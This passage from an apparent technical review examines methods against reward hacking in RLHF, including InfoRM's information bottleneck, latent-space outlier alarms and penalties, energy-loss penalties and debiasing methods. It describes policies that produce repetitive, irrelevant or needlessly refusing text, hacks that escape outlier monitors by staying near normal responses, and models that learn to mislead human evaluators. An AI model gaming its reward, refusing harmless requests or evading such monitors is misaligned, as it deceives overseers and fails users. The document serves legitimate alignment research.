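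The last two columns use test data from the same source as the training data, and there the bottleneck made almost no difference, apart from a gain of 2.4 points for Llama3-8B on harmlessness. InfoRM was always more accurate on the other benchmarks and on HelpSteer, a fourth outside dataset, where it gained 0.8 to 3.0 points. Some of the gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, has 817 questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and only the gain for Llama2-7B is clearly larger than that. On RewardBench, a broad benchmark of reward models, the gain shrinks from 3.8 points for the weakest base model to 1.2 for the strongest. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the result leaves open how much a bottleneck would improve a larger and better reward model.

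The bottleneck seems to have acted as a tie-breaker, selecting a reward model that predicts Anthropic's labels as well as the standard one and transfers somewhat better to other data. The pattern fits this explanation better than the removal of predictive shortcuts. If the standard reward model relied on length because length predicts Anthropic's labels, and InfoRM stopped using it, InfoRM would probably have lost some accuracy on Anthropic's test data, unless other features supplied the same information, but its accuracy there hardly changed.

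RM-Bench comes closest to testing the central claim, because it was designed to check whether reward models detect subtle errors in content and resist the influence of style. The gains on this benchmark were among the smallest, between 0.4 and 1.2 points.

### Shorter answers as evidence

As evidence that the bottleneck filters out length, Miao and colleagues report that policies trained with InfoRM wrote significantly shorter responses than those trained with the standard reward model. An appendix to the 2024 paper plots average response length during training on about a dozen datasets. The 2025 paper repeats the comparison for Llama2-7B on two datasets, with the same result.

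These plots measure the policy's responses, but the claim is about what the reward model uses. A policy that hacks its reward model often produces long, repetitive text. Anything that prevents or delays hacking will therefore shorten the average response, even if the reward model is as biased towards length as before. A strong KL penalty or stopping training early could have the same effect.

Tests of the reward model itself would be more informative. One could lengthen responses without adding content and measure how their scores change, or train a simple classifier to predict a response's length from its latent representation. The classifier should fail if the bottleneck has removed information about length.

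Miao and colleagues also report that InfoRM reduced excessive caution, the tendency to refuse harmless requests, and give examples in which the policy trained with InfoRM answers a benign question that other policies avoid. Such refusals may be a clearer case of a shortcut than length, since they arise when a policy trained on many harmful prompts applies a safe response unnecessarily. But the examples again show how the policy behaves, not which features the reward model stopped using.

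The improvement may also have a simpler cause. The penalty discourages large means in the latent space, which could keep the reward model's scores from growing as much on unusual responses. Smaller rewards would make the critic's task easier, much as a cap does, even if the reward model relied on the same features.

### Policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters

The 2024 experiments with human preference data used Vicuna-7B as the SFT model and Anthropic's comparisons to train the reward model. Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with a standard reward model (with and without a KL penalty) and two methods that combine several reward models. One is an ensemble, which averages the models' scores and subtracts a penalty when they disagree. The other is WARM, which averages the models' weights into a single model. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with their order reversed the second time.

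InfoRM beat all of them on both parts of Anthropic's data. The win and loss rates, in percent, with ties making up the rest, were:

| InfoRM's opponent | Helpful: wins / losses | Harmless: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 57.0 / 16.0 | 57.1 / 16.6 |
| Standard reward model | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 |
| Ensemble | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 |
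| WARM | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 |

On AlpacaFarm instructions, InfoRM's lead over WARM almost disappeared, with 30.3% wins and 29.2% losses. On Reddit summaries, InfoRM beat the standard reward model with a KL penalty by 68.6% to 9.8%. The bottleneck also combined well with the other methods. For example, an ensemble of InfoRM models beat an ordinary ensemble by 48.7% to 15.6% on helpfulness.

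Language models that act as judges tend to favour longer answers, so length probably doesn't explain why InfoRM's shorter responses won. Miao and colleagues also searched for the best learning rate and KL coefficient for the baselines, which makes the comparison fairer. InfoRM worked best with a β_IB of 0.1 and 128 dimensions, each the largest of the three values they considered. The choice of 128 dimensions over 32 suggests that the benefit comes more from the noise and the penalty than from a short representation.

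The 2025 paper gives a less favourable picture. It covers four base models and trains each policy on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. InfoRM still clearly beat the standard reward model without a KL penalty. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, it won 69.7% of comparisons and lost 5.9%. Against the standard reward model with a KL penalty, the wins and losses were:

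| Base model | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 45.2 / 19.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 39.6 / 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 61.5 / 13.4 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 39.6 / 32.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 56.4 / 10.6 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 24.0 / 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 44.8 / 19.5 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 31.5 / 35.5 |

InfoRM won easily on the helpfulness prompts and on AlpacaFarm. On the two safety datasets, it led modestly with Llama2-7B and by less with Mistral-7B, but lost more often than it won with Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table captions nevertheless describe InfoRM and its extension as consistently superior. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that InfoRM's win rate on harmlessness prompts declined late in training, which they attribute to remaining reward hacking. A bottleneck alone was therefore not enough to replace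 a KL penalty on safety prompts.

The mixture of prompts appears to matter. With twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, InfoRM beat the KL-penalised baseline on harmlessness by 44.4% to 11.4%. Miao and colleagues describe this as a test with a lower risk of hacking. But the figures almost exactly match those of the 2024 experiments, so they are probably the same results and should not count as a second confirmation.

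These comparisons also favour the baseline in one respect, because only the standard reward model has a KL penalty. The paper does not directly compare the two reward models when both have a KL penalty, but it compares each with the same third policy, an InfoRM policy with an additional penalty in the latent space. On harmlessness with Llama2-7B, this third policy beat the standard reward model with a KL penalty by 26.7 points (wins minus losses) and InfoRM with a KL penalty by 5.8. The leads were 25.0 and 6.1 points with Mistral-7B, 23.3 and 6.0 with Llama3-8B, and 6.8 and 4.1 with Qwen2.5-7B. On helpfulness prompts, the lead was also smaller over InfoRM than over the standard reward model for every base model. Pairwise judgements need not be transitive, but these suggest that the bottleneck adds something to a KL penalty, though perhaps little on harmlessness with Qwen2.5-7B.

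### Penalising a named feature

Other methods specify which feature the reward model should ignore. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains two output heads on a shared representation. One head learns to track length, and the other learns to predict preferences with as little correlation with length as possible. Reinforcement learning then uses only the preference head. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. An information bottleneck can retain a shortcut that predicts the preference labels. *ODIN* addresses this problem only for length, and only as far as a correlation coefficient can detect it. A reward that peaks at a medium length could still go undetected because its correlation with length can be close to zero.

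Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from the causal idea that changing only an irrelevant feature of a response should not change its reward. They group responses by that feature, such as short and long ones, and penalise differences between the groups' distributions of internal representations. In their experiments, this reduced reliance on several shortcuts, including length and sycophancy (agreeing with the user). Li and colleagues object that such a constraint can be too strict and may force similar scores on groups that really differ.

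The method of Li and colleagues, called DIR, keeps the language of information theory but changes what the penalty applies to. It maximises

I(prediction; input) − λ · I(prediction; b)

where the prediction is the reward model's choice between two responses, b is the feature to ignore, for example which response is longer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term again leads to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For the second, another network q learns to infer b from the reward model's hidden states, written H. For pair i in a batch, the penalty is

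log q(bᵢ | Hᵢ) − average over j of log q(bⱼ | Hᵢ)

This difference is large when the hidden states predict the pair's own b better than they predict the values of b from other pairs. Training alternates between improving q's predictions and updating the reward model to make b harder to predict. The score is computed from the hidden states, so it cannot contain more information about b than they do. The penalty has the wrong sign in the published loss, so minimising that loss would increase the information about b, but the surrounding text makes clear that the penalty is meant to reduce it.

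Li and colleagues report that DIR reduced length, format and sycophancy biases and also improved the trained policies on general benchmarks. Unlike ODIN's correlation, mutual information covers nonlinear relationships, and b can be a category such as the format of an answer. However, the estimate depends on q, so if q fails to capture one way in which the hidden states encode length, the penalty does not reduce it.

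Unlike InfoRM, all of these methods need someone to name the shortcut in advance. They can also remove too much information. A thorough answer is usually longer than a superficial one, so a reward model whose choices contain no information about length cannot fully reward thoroughness. The penalty has to be strong enough to reduce the bias but weak enough to limit this loss.

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) take almost the opposite approach to the bottleneck. They keep the language model's original output head and continue to train the shared hidden states to generate text while a new head learns the reward. This preserves general knowledge that training on preferences alone might destroy. They report markedly better accuracy on unfamiliar data and less overoptimisation. Both this method, which retains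 information, and InfoRM, which discards it, improve accuracy outside the training distribution, so such an improvement is weak evidence that a reward model has filtered out spurious features.

### Latent-variable reward models in 2026

Several reward models from 2026 also place a probabilistic representation between the response and the score. *VRM* (2026) models how a person reaches a judgement. One set of hidden variables describes the features of the response, and another gives the weight of each objective. The weights depend on the prompt, so safety counts for more when a prompt invites a harmful answer. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, which rewards a good fit to the data and penalises divergence from a prior distribution. This objective is similar in form to InfoRM's loss, and VRM uses the same reparameterisation trick. But VRM's hidden variables are meant to separate the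 reasons for a preference, whereas InfoRM's single latent space has no assigned meaning.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also aims to divide the representation so that the reward depends less on length and style.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the reward from hidden factors that are non-negative and sparse, so only a few are active. The factors for an individual response are meant to separate its qualities, while sparsity across the whole dataset is meant to suppress spurious ones. They report less overoptimisation, greater robustness to changes in the data, and more interpretable rewards than strong baselines. The objection to InfoRM also applies to sparsity, because a factor that represents length and helps predict many labels is worth keeping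 even when the model can use only a few factors. A separate factor for length would at least make the bias easier to find and remove by hand.

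## Using outliers in the bottleneck as an alarm and a penalty

A reward model with an information bottleneck may still rely on shortcuts, so a policy trained on InfoRM may still hack its reward. Miao and colleagues noticed that hacked responses tend to lie far from the SFT model's responses in InfoRM's latent space. They first used this distance as an alarm during training, and later subtracted it from the reward. Both uses assume that a response unlike the SFT model's is probably hacked.

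### Where hacked responses lie

Training on human preference data provides no gold reward, so Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 which responses were hacked. They told it to count a response as hacked if it is severely repetitive, refuses a harmless request out of excessive caution, or includes content that has little to do with the question. In one example, a policy answered a question about soil for cacti, wished the user luck with their gardening, and then explained how to move a succulent outdoors.

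They then passed responses from the SFT model and the trained policy through InfoRM's encoder and plotted the outputs with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Most of the responses that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked lay far from the SFT responses, while the policy's normal responses overlapped with the SFT ones. The policy does not have to be trained on InfoRM to show this separation. Most of the hacked responses came from policies trained on an ordinary reward model, and InfoRM was used only to analyse them.

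Miao and colleagues found this pattern in 2024 with prompts from sixteen datasets, and again in the extended version of 2025 with four base models and fifteen datasets. The sixty combinations in the extended version amount to far fewer independent tests, because the datasets only supplied prompts for the plots. The policies had all trained on Anthropic's prompts, so the fifteen plots for each base model show the same training run on different prompts.

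In the latent space of an ordinary reward model, the responses were more scattered, and some outliers were not hacked. Miao and colleagues conclude that only InfoRM's latent space is suitable for detecting hacking. They base this on a comparison of t-SNE plots, which do not reliably preserve the distances between separate groups of points. They do not report how well a numerical distance would detect hacking from an ordinary reward model's hidden states, so the claim that outliers indicate hacking only in InfoRM is weaker than the claim that they indicate it in InfoRM.

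### The Cluster Separation Index

The Cluster Separation Index (CSI), from the 2024 paper, condenses such a plot into one number. An algorithm called DBSCAN groups the policy's responses into clusters in the latent space. For each cluster Cᵢ, one computes the centre and its Euclidean distance dᵢ to the nearest SFT response. The index adds up these distances, weighted by the number of responses in each cluster:

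CSI = Σᵢ |Cᵢ| · dᵢ

Suppose 90 of 100 responses form a cluster whose centre is 0.2 from the nearest SFT response, and the other 10 form a cluster at a distance of 8. The index is 90 · 0.2 + 10 · 8 = 98. If 20 more responses move to the distant cluster, the index rises to 254.

On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 for a policy trained on the ordinary reward model, when outliers appeared in the plots, and stayed high afterwards. It remained much lower for the policy trained on InfoRM.

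The definition has some weaknesses. Because the index is a sum, it grows with the number of responses, so values from test sets of different sizes are not comparable. DBSCAN also leaves isolated points outside any cluster and usually gives them all the same label. The published pseudocode would then treat them as one cluster, and two outliers on opposite sides of the SFT responses could have a centre among those responses.

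Miao and colleagues also suggest choosing InfoRM settings that give a low index, and report that the index was lowest at the settings with the best win rates. However, a larger bottleneck coefficient β_IB pulls all representations towards zero, which tends to shrink Euclidean distances. If the index for each version of InfoRM is computed in that version's own latent space, this shrinkage may explain part of the drop.

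The index can also be used to stop training automatically. At each evaluation, a rule divides the size of the latest change in the index by the average size of all earlier changes, and stops training if the ratio exceeds 10. If earlier changes averaged 2 points, a change of more than 20 would end the run. The rule can therefore detect a sudden jump but not a steady rise, since equal changes always give a ratio of 1. It also needs at least one earlier change, and a sharp fall in the index would trigger it too. By the time training stops, the policy has already changed, so one would want to return to the checkpoint before the jump. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their alarm has some delay and requires fresh responses to test prompts during training.

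### Mahalanobis distance

The 2025 paper replaces Euclidean distance with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a point is given the spread of the data in each direction. For a latent vector s,

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

where μ is the mean of the SFT responses' latent vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing the deviation in each dimension by its standard deviation and then taking the ordinary distance. The covariance matrix extends the idea to correlated dimensions.

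For an example in two dimensions, let the SFT responses have mean 0 and variance 1 in both, with a correlation of 0.8. The points then form a narrow diagonal cloud in which both coordinates tend to be high or low together. The formula becomes

D² = (s₁² + s₂² − 1.6 · s₁ · s₂) / 0.36

If the cloud is Gaussian, the chance that an SFT response lies at least as far out as a given point is exp(−D²/2). This is the p-value in the table:

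| Response | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.11 | 0.11 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 0.007 |
| (2, −2) | 2.83 | 6.32 | 0.000000002 |

The response at (2, 2) is far from the centre but lies along the cloud, where SFT responses are fairly common. The one at (1, −1) is only half as far from the centre, but SFT responses rarely combine a high first coordinate with a low second one.

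With Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm prompts, only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from the others. The two groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, which the Cluster Separation Index uses, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all responses.

### The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

Miao and colleagues' new alarm is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), the share of the policy's responses that are statistical outliers. They compute D² for each response, using the mean and covariance of the SFT responses. If the SFT vectors are Gaussian with d dimensions, their D² values follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value for each of the policy's responses. A response is an outlier if its p-value is below 0.01. In the two-dimensional example, the cutoff is a distance of 3.03, so two of the three responses are outliers.

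A MOP of 1% is normal, since 1% of SFT responses would also fall below the threshold. In a high-dimensional space, a small change in the responses can push MOP above this level. If the test uses all 128 dimensions of InfoRM's latent space, a typical SFT response is about 11.3 from the mean, and the threshold corresponds to a distance of about 13.0. If training made the responses 10% more spread out in every dimension without moving their centre, about 24% of them would count as outliers, even though none would look strange in any single dimension.

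The test also relies on preprocessing that the paper describes only in two footnotes. Because the SFT vectors are not exactly Gaussian, Miao and colleagues keep only those within a high-probability ellipsoid around the mean. This removes the most unusual SFT responses from the comparison and makes the estimated spread too small. In two dimensions, for example, removing the outermost 5% before estimating the covariance would raise the share of all SFT responses that count as outliers from 1% to about 2%. Miao and colleagues also apply a mapping that preserves local differences, partly to make hacked responses stand out as outliers. This mapping may exaggerate the separation that the test is supposed to measure.

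The MOP was low early in training and then rose sharply for policies trained on the ordinary reward model, but it stayed low with InfoRM. The paper tracks it for all four base models on three datasets, and for Llama2-7B on all fifteen datasets. The MOP rose late in training when β_IB was below 0.1, and 0.1 also gave the best win rate. This agreement is useful evidence because the win rate comes from GPT-4's comparisons of responses, which do not use the latent space. The MOP can only detect too little restraint, because a policy that never moved away from the SFT model would have a MOP of about 1% despite having learned nothing.

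Miao and colleagues also used the MOP to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B on the ordinary reward model. On AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the policy stopped early had a higher win rate than both the fully trained policy and one trained with a KL penalty. They show these results only in a chart and do not compare the alarm with simpler stopping rules. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, so a fixed limit on the KL divergence would have been a natural comparison.

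### Subtracting the distance from the reward

IB latent regularisation (IBL) uses the same distance as a penalty. The policy now maximises the average of

r(x, y) − γ · D(s)

where s is the latent vector of the response and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The best value in the experiments was 0.1. With this value, the three responses in the two-dimensional example would lose 0.21, 0.32 and 0.63 points.

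A KL penalty applies to any change in the policy's token probabilities, whereas IBL penalizes only changes that affect the latent vector from InfoRM's encoder, so a new wording with the same latent vector adds no penalty. IBL also takes little extra compute because the reward model already produces the latent vector, while a KL penalty requires running the SFT model on every response.

IBL penalizes each response separately, although Miao and colleagues describe it as a constraint on the distribution of responses. A policy that gave only average-looking answers would therefore receive only a small penalty, even if it had lost all variety. A KL penalty would discourage that loss of variety.

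IBL barely penalizes small changes in 128 dimensions. A typical SFT response already has a distance of about 11.3, and moving it one standard deviation in a new direction adds only 0.04. Moving it ten standard deviations adds 3.8, which is a penalty of 0.38 points at γ = 0.1. The penalty for any move is at most γ points per standard deviation. If the reward model's score rises by half a point per standard deviation in some direction, then at γ = 0.1 the total reward keeps increasing the further the policy moves that way. IBL therefore does not cap the reward, and the right γ depends on the scale of the scores.

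### The link to pessimistic reinforcement learning

A pessimistic algorithm assumes that the true reward is as low as the data plausibly allow. Suppose the reward is a weight times a single feature s, and the comparisons show that the weight is between 0.8 and 1.2, with a best estimate of 1. At s = 1, the reward could be as low as 0.8, which is 0.2 below the estimate. At s = 10, it could be as low as 8, which is 2 below. The worst-case reward is therefore the estimated reward minus a penalty of 0.2 · |s|, which grows with distance from the origin.

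Miao and colleagues extend this to many dimensions. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum θᵀs of the latent features and that the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions in which the training responses varied a lot, because those comparisons reveal the weight precisely. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the lowest reward that any weights in the ellipsoid give to a response is

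θ̂ᵀs − √B · √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s)

where θ̂ is the estimate and B sets the size of the ellipsoid. The second term has the form of the Mahalanobis distance from zero. Moving the reference point from zero to the SFT mean turns it into the IBL penalty.

They call the two objectives equivalent, but the proof needs assumptions that hold only roughly in their experiments. It assumes the score is a weighted sum, whereas InfoRM computes it with a small neural network. It also assumes the compared responses are independent samples from the SFT model, but the comparisons came from Anthropic's dataset, the SFT models were trained on ShareGPT conversations, and the two responses in a pair share a prompt. Another step chooses the worst weights separately for each response, although a single set of weights must apply to all of them. This makes the final objective more pessimistic than the one at the start of the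 proof. Finally, the uncertainty about the weights should shrink as comparisons accumulate, while γ is set by trial and error.

The argument is still reasonable as a motivation. It also assumes less than the alarm does, only that the score of an unusual response is uncertain and not that the response is bad.

### What the penalty adds

Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM policies trained with IBL to InfoRM policies trained with no penalty and with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the responses. The table gives the wins and losses of the IBL policy in percent:

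| Base model | No penalty, helpful | No penalty, harmless | KL penalty, helpful | KL penalty, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |

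IBL adds little on helpfulness prompts, except perhaps with Mistral-7B, and clearly more on harmlessness prompts. Results were similar on two other datasets. IBL's lead over InfoRM without a penalty was 1 to 13 points on AlpacaFarm and 18 to 25 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety prompts.

On helpfulness, the IBL policy is far ahead of the KL-penalised policy but only slightly ahead of the one with no penalty. The large lead therefore probably comes mostly from the KL penalty reducing InfoRM's helpfulness rather than from IBL improving it. On harmlessness, a penalty is clearly useful, but IBL is only slightly ahead of KL. IBL's main advantage in these runs is that it restrained the policy on safety prompts with almost no loss of helpfulness.

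The benefit also depends on how much hacking is left to prevent. In the lower-risk run with twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, the IBL policy won 28.5% of harmlessness comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 19.8%. On helpfulness, it won 26.3% and lost 24.0%.

### The energy-loss penalty

A penalty can also use the policy's internal signals rather than the reward model's. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A layer's energy loss is the energy of its input minus the energy of its output, averaged over the tokens of the response. If the input for one token is (3, −2, 1) and the output is (2, −1, 1), the energy falls from 6 to 4, a loss of 2.

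They found that the energy loss in the policy's final layer rose during PPO training, and that it rose most for the responses GPT-4 labelled as hacked. Other layers showed less consistent trends. Their algorithm, energy loss-aware PPO (EPPO), replaces the reward with

r(x, y) − η · |ΔE_SFT(x) − ΔE_policy(x)|

where ΔE is the final layer's energy loss and η is the strength of the penalty. The SFT value is computed in advance for each prompt, so every prompt has its own reference, whereas IBL uses a single mean for all prompts. The absolute value means that EPPO also penalises a fall in energy loss, although the loss only rose in practice.

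Miao and colleagues explain the link to hacking with a theorem about the mutual information between prompt and response, which is low when responses have little to do with their prompts:

I(X; Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

Here σ is a positive constant and α is the layer's average output energy minus its average input energy. The paper argues that a higher energy loss lowers this bound as long as the loss stays below −α. But by these definitions, −α is the average energy loss. The expectation on the right is therefore the variance of the energy loss, and raising the loss of every response by the same amount would not change the bound. Hacked responses tend to have high energy losses, and the bound rises for losses above −α. The paper acknowledges that the effect above this threshold is an open question, but an explanation of hacking is most needed in that range.

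The experimental evidence is stronger. Responses with excessive energy loss depended less on their prompts, as measured by how much harder they became to predict when the prompt was removed. Against PPO with a KL penalty, the EPPO policy with Llama3-8B won 59% of helpfulness comparisons and lost 11%, and it won 46% of harmlessness comparisons and lost 21%. With Mistral-7B, the harmlessness result was almost even, at 36% to 34%.

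EPPO with an ordinary reward model beat a policy trained on InfoRM by 40% to 21% on helpfulness and 48% to 20% on harmlessness, again with Llama3-8B. InfoRM with the energy penalty beat InfoRM alone by 46% to 17% on helpfulness and 60% to 15% on harmlessness. These margins are larger than those for IBL with the same base model, but the two sets of results come from separate experiments, and the 2025 InfoRM paper does not use EPPO as a baseline.

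### Unusual responses and hacked responses

The evidence that outliers are hacks covers only the faults that GPT-4 was told to find. Repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant text are conspicuous, and a competent SFT model seldom produces them, so it is not surprising that they lie far from its responses. GPT-4 was not told to look for fluent falsehoods or flattery. Miao and colleagues report that people agreed with GPT-4's labels more than 95% of the time, which supports the accuracy of the labels but does not show that they cover every kind of hack.

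Some hacks may well lie among the normal responses. If the encoder gives a confident false answer nearly the same latent vector as a correct one, the reward model scores the two about equally and the alarm misses the false one. When the policy trains on InfoRM itself, such a hack can gain only limited reward, because the score depends only on the latent vector and a response among the SFT responses cannot score much higher than its neighbours. A response with a much higher score has to lie farther away, where the alarm has a good chance of detecting it. This limit does not apply to a policy trained on another reward model, which may give a very high score to a response that InfoRM's encoder places among the normal ones.

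Genuine improvements can also produce outliers. If the SFT model rarely checks its calculations and the policy learns to do so every time, the policy's responses may leave the SFT cluster. In the published plots, the policy's normal responses stayed close to the SFT responses, and IBL did not reduce helpfulness. But these policies started from models already trained on chat conversations and learned more of the same kind of dialogue, so a policy that acquires a new skill would be a harder test.

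If hacks are rare, even a good alarm can flag mostly normal responses. Suppose 5% of responses are hacked, and 90% of those count as outliers, along with 10% of normal responses. Then only 32% of the outliers are hacked. Miao and colleagues plot the distances to show that hacked and normal responses separate, but they do not report how many hacks the 0.01 threshold misses or how many normal responses it flags. A sudden rise in the MOP may still be informative, since it is measured against the same policy's earlier level.

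The low MOP of policies trained with IBL is weak evidence that they hack less. IBL penalises Mahalanobis distance and the MOP counts responses with a large Mahalanobis distance, so the penalty lowers the metric by construction. Win rates and hack labels from GPT-4 are better evidence because they do not use the distance. However, Miao and colleagues, citing a limited budget, relied on latent outliers to compare hacking under InfoRM with hacking under ensembles and other reward models. EPPO also reduced the number of outliers in InfoRM's latent space, and this result is more informative because EPPO's penalty does not involve that space.

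Using the distance as a penalty may also make it a worse alarm, since training then favors hacks that stay close to the SFT responses. An InfoRM model trained separately and kept out of the reward would give a more independent reading, though it might miss some of the same hacks.

The simulations with a gold reward would test the alarm more directly, because they show when quality starts to fall. They could show whether the alarm goes off before or after that point, and whether it gives a better warning than the KL divergence from the SFT model. The published tests of the alarm use policies trained on human preferences, so GPT-4 has to replace the gold reward.

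## Comparing the methods across studies

Studies of reward shaping and information bottlenecks use different models, judges and KL penalties, and measure results at different points in training. Two methods, the log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transform and ODIN, did well in their designers' experiments but badly in another group's. Comparing policies at the same stage of training and accounting for what each study measured resolves most of the disagreement.

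### Measures of exploitation

In simulations, the gold reward shows directly when quality stops rising with the proxy reward, but it misses any error that the gold and proxy models share. It also requires training the proxy on the gold model's labels, so it is unavailable in experiments on human preference data. Scores from the larger reward model that Wang and colleagues used as a substitute are weaker evidence, because that model may share the proxy's mistakes.

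A win rate from a language-model judge needs no gold model and works with any prompts. It misses errors that the judge cannot detect, such as plausible falsehoods, and the order and length of the responses can influence its verdict. It also doesn't measure how much better the winner is, so a policy that improves every answer slightly can win every comparison.

Win rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers treat ties differently. If a policy wins 50% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 20%, its win rate is 65% if ties count as half a win and 71% if they are excluded. *ODIN* (2024) uses a "win score" of 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / comparisons, which would be 80 for the same results.

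AlpacaEval 2.0 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. The adjustment can reverse a result. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the final policy trained with the LSC transform had a win rate of 53.8% against the SFT model, which fell to 47.6% after length control.

Researchers can also count known shortcuts, such as lists or referrals to a doctor. These counts miss shortcuts that nobody has thought of, and a policy may replace one shortcut with another. Chen, Zhu and colleagues use average response length as an indicator of hacking because it is easy to measure and usually rises when hacking occurs. But hacked text isn't always recognisable by its length. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, Fu and colleagues' hacked policy began its response with "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic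 threads".

Human ratings come closest to the real target, but they are expensive, so the samples are small. Raters also have biases, and their instructions influence which responses they prefer. Chen, Zhu and colleagues asked eight college students to compare responses to 60 prompts in each of three groups. With 60 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The guidelines included brevity as a criterion, which could favour a method designed to reduce verbosity, but comparing policies with similar average lengths reduced this problem. People can also miss hacks. Fu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models learned to mislead human evaluators during RLHF.

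### The main studies side by side

Most of the evidence on the LSC transform, ODIN, InfoRM and Preference As Reward (PAR) comes from the four studies below. PAR, developed by Fu and colleagues, uses the sigmoid of the centred reward, σ(z), averaged over several reference responses (ten by default). The first table shows how the researchers trained their policies.

| Study | Policy | Reward model | Algorithm | KL coefficient |
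|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | PaLM-2-XXS | T5-base, 220 million parameters | PPO | 0.02–0.14 with the transform, 0.09–0.29 without (helpfulness) |
| *ODIN* | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B | PPO, ReMax | 0.0025–0.02 (PPO), 0.001–0.01 (ReMax) |
| Miao and colleagues | Four models, 7–8 billion parameters | The same four models | PPO | No penalty, except in the KL comparisons |
| Fu and colleagues | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-2B | PPO, GRPO | 0.005, with higher values in one experiment |

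ReMax is a variant of REINFORCE that needs no critic. Its baseline is the reward of the response the policy generates by always picking the most probable next token.

The second table shows what each group tested and how it chose the policies to compare.

| Study | Own method | Other methods tested | Judge | Policies compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LSC | Centring alone, log-sigmoid alone | T5-XXL, PaLM 2 | Converged policies at equal KL divergence |
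| *ODIN* | ODIN | Reward clipping, length penalty, DPO | GPT-4, students | Best checkpoints at each length |
| Miao and colleagues | InfoRM, IBL | Ensembles, WARM, KL penalty | GPT-4 | Policies throughout training |
| Fu and colleagues | PAR | LSC, ODIN, WARM and four others | DeepSeek-V3 | Last checkpoint and best checkpoint |

All four groups tested their own method and also chose the settings for its competitors, as Shen and colleagues did for contrastive rewards.

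The last column of the second table matters most for the two conflicts. A method that raises peak quality does well in comparisons of the best checkpoints, while one that only delays the decline does well in comparisons of the last checkpoints, provided that training ends after the baseline has declined and before the method itself does.

### Does the log-sigmoid transform prevent hacking?

Wang and colleagues found that policies trained with the LSC transform beat those trained on raw scores at every KL divergence they tested. Fu and colleagues concluded that the same transform fails to prevent hacking, because the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell.

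Both groups nevertheless rank LSC above the raw score. In the runs by Fu and colleagues, the final LSC policy still won 53.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the SFT model, while the policy trained on raw scores won 0.37%. On MT-Bench, the LSC policy scored 4.82, the raw-score policy 1.93 and the SFT model 4.56. LSC therefore prevented most of the collapse, although the policy lost much of its earlier gain.

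At its best checkpoint, the LSC policy had a length-controlled win rate of 72.2%, the highest of the nine methods that Fu and colleagues compared, counting plain PPO. The others ranged from 69.0% to 70.5%, with PAR at 69.4%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and chance could explain these differences. The LSC policy learned about as well as any other, and the disagreement is only about what happened after that checkpoint.

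Training length does not explain why LSC held up in Wang and colleagues' study but deteriorated in Fu and colleagues' study, which trained for much less time. Wang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps with a batch size of 32, or 640,000 responses. Fu and colleagues made one pass over about 33,000 prompts, with a lower learning rate.

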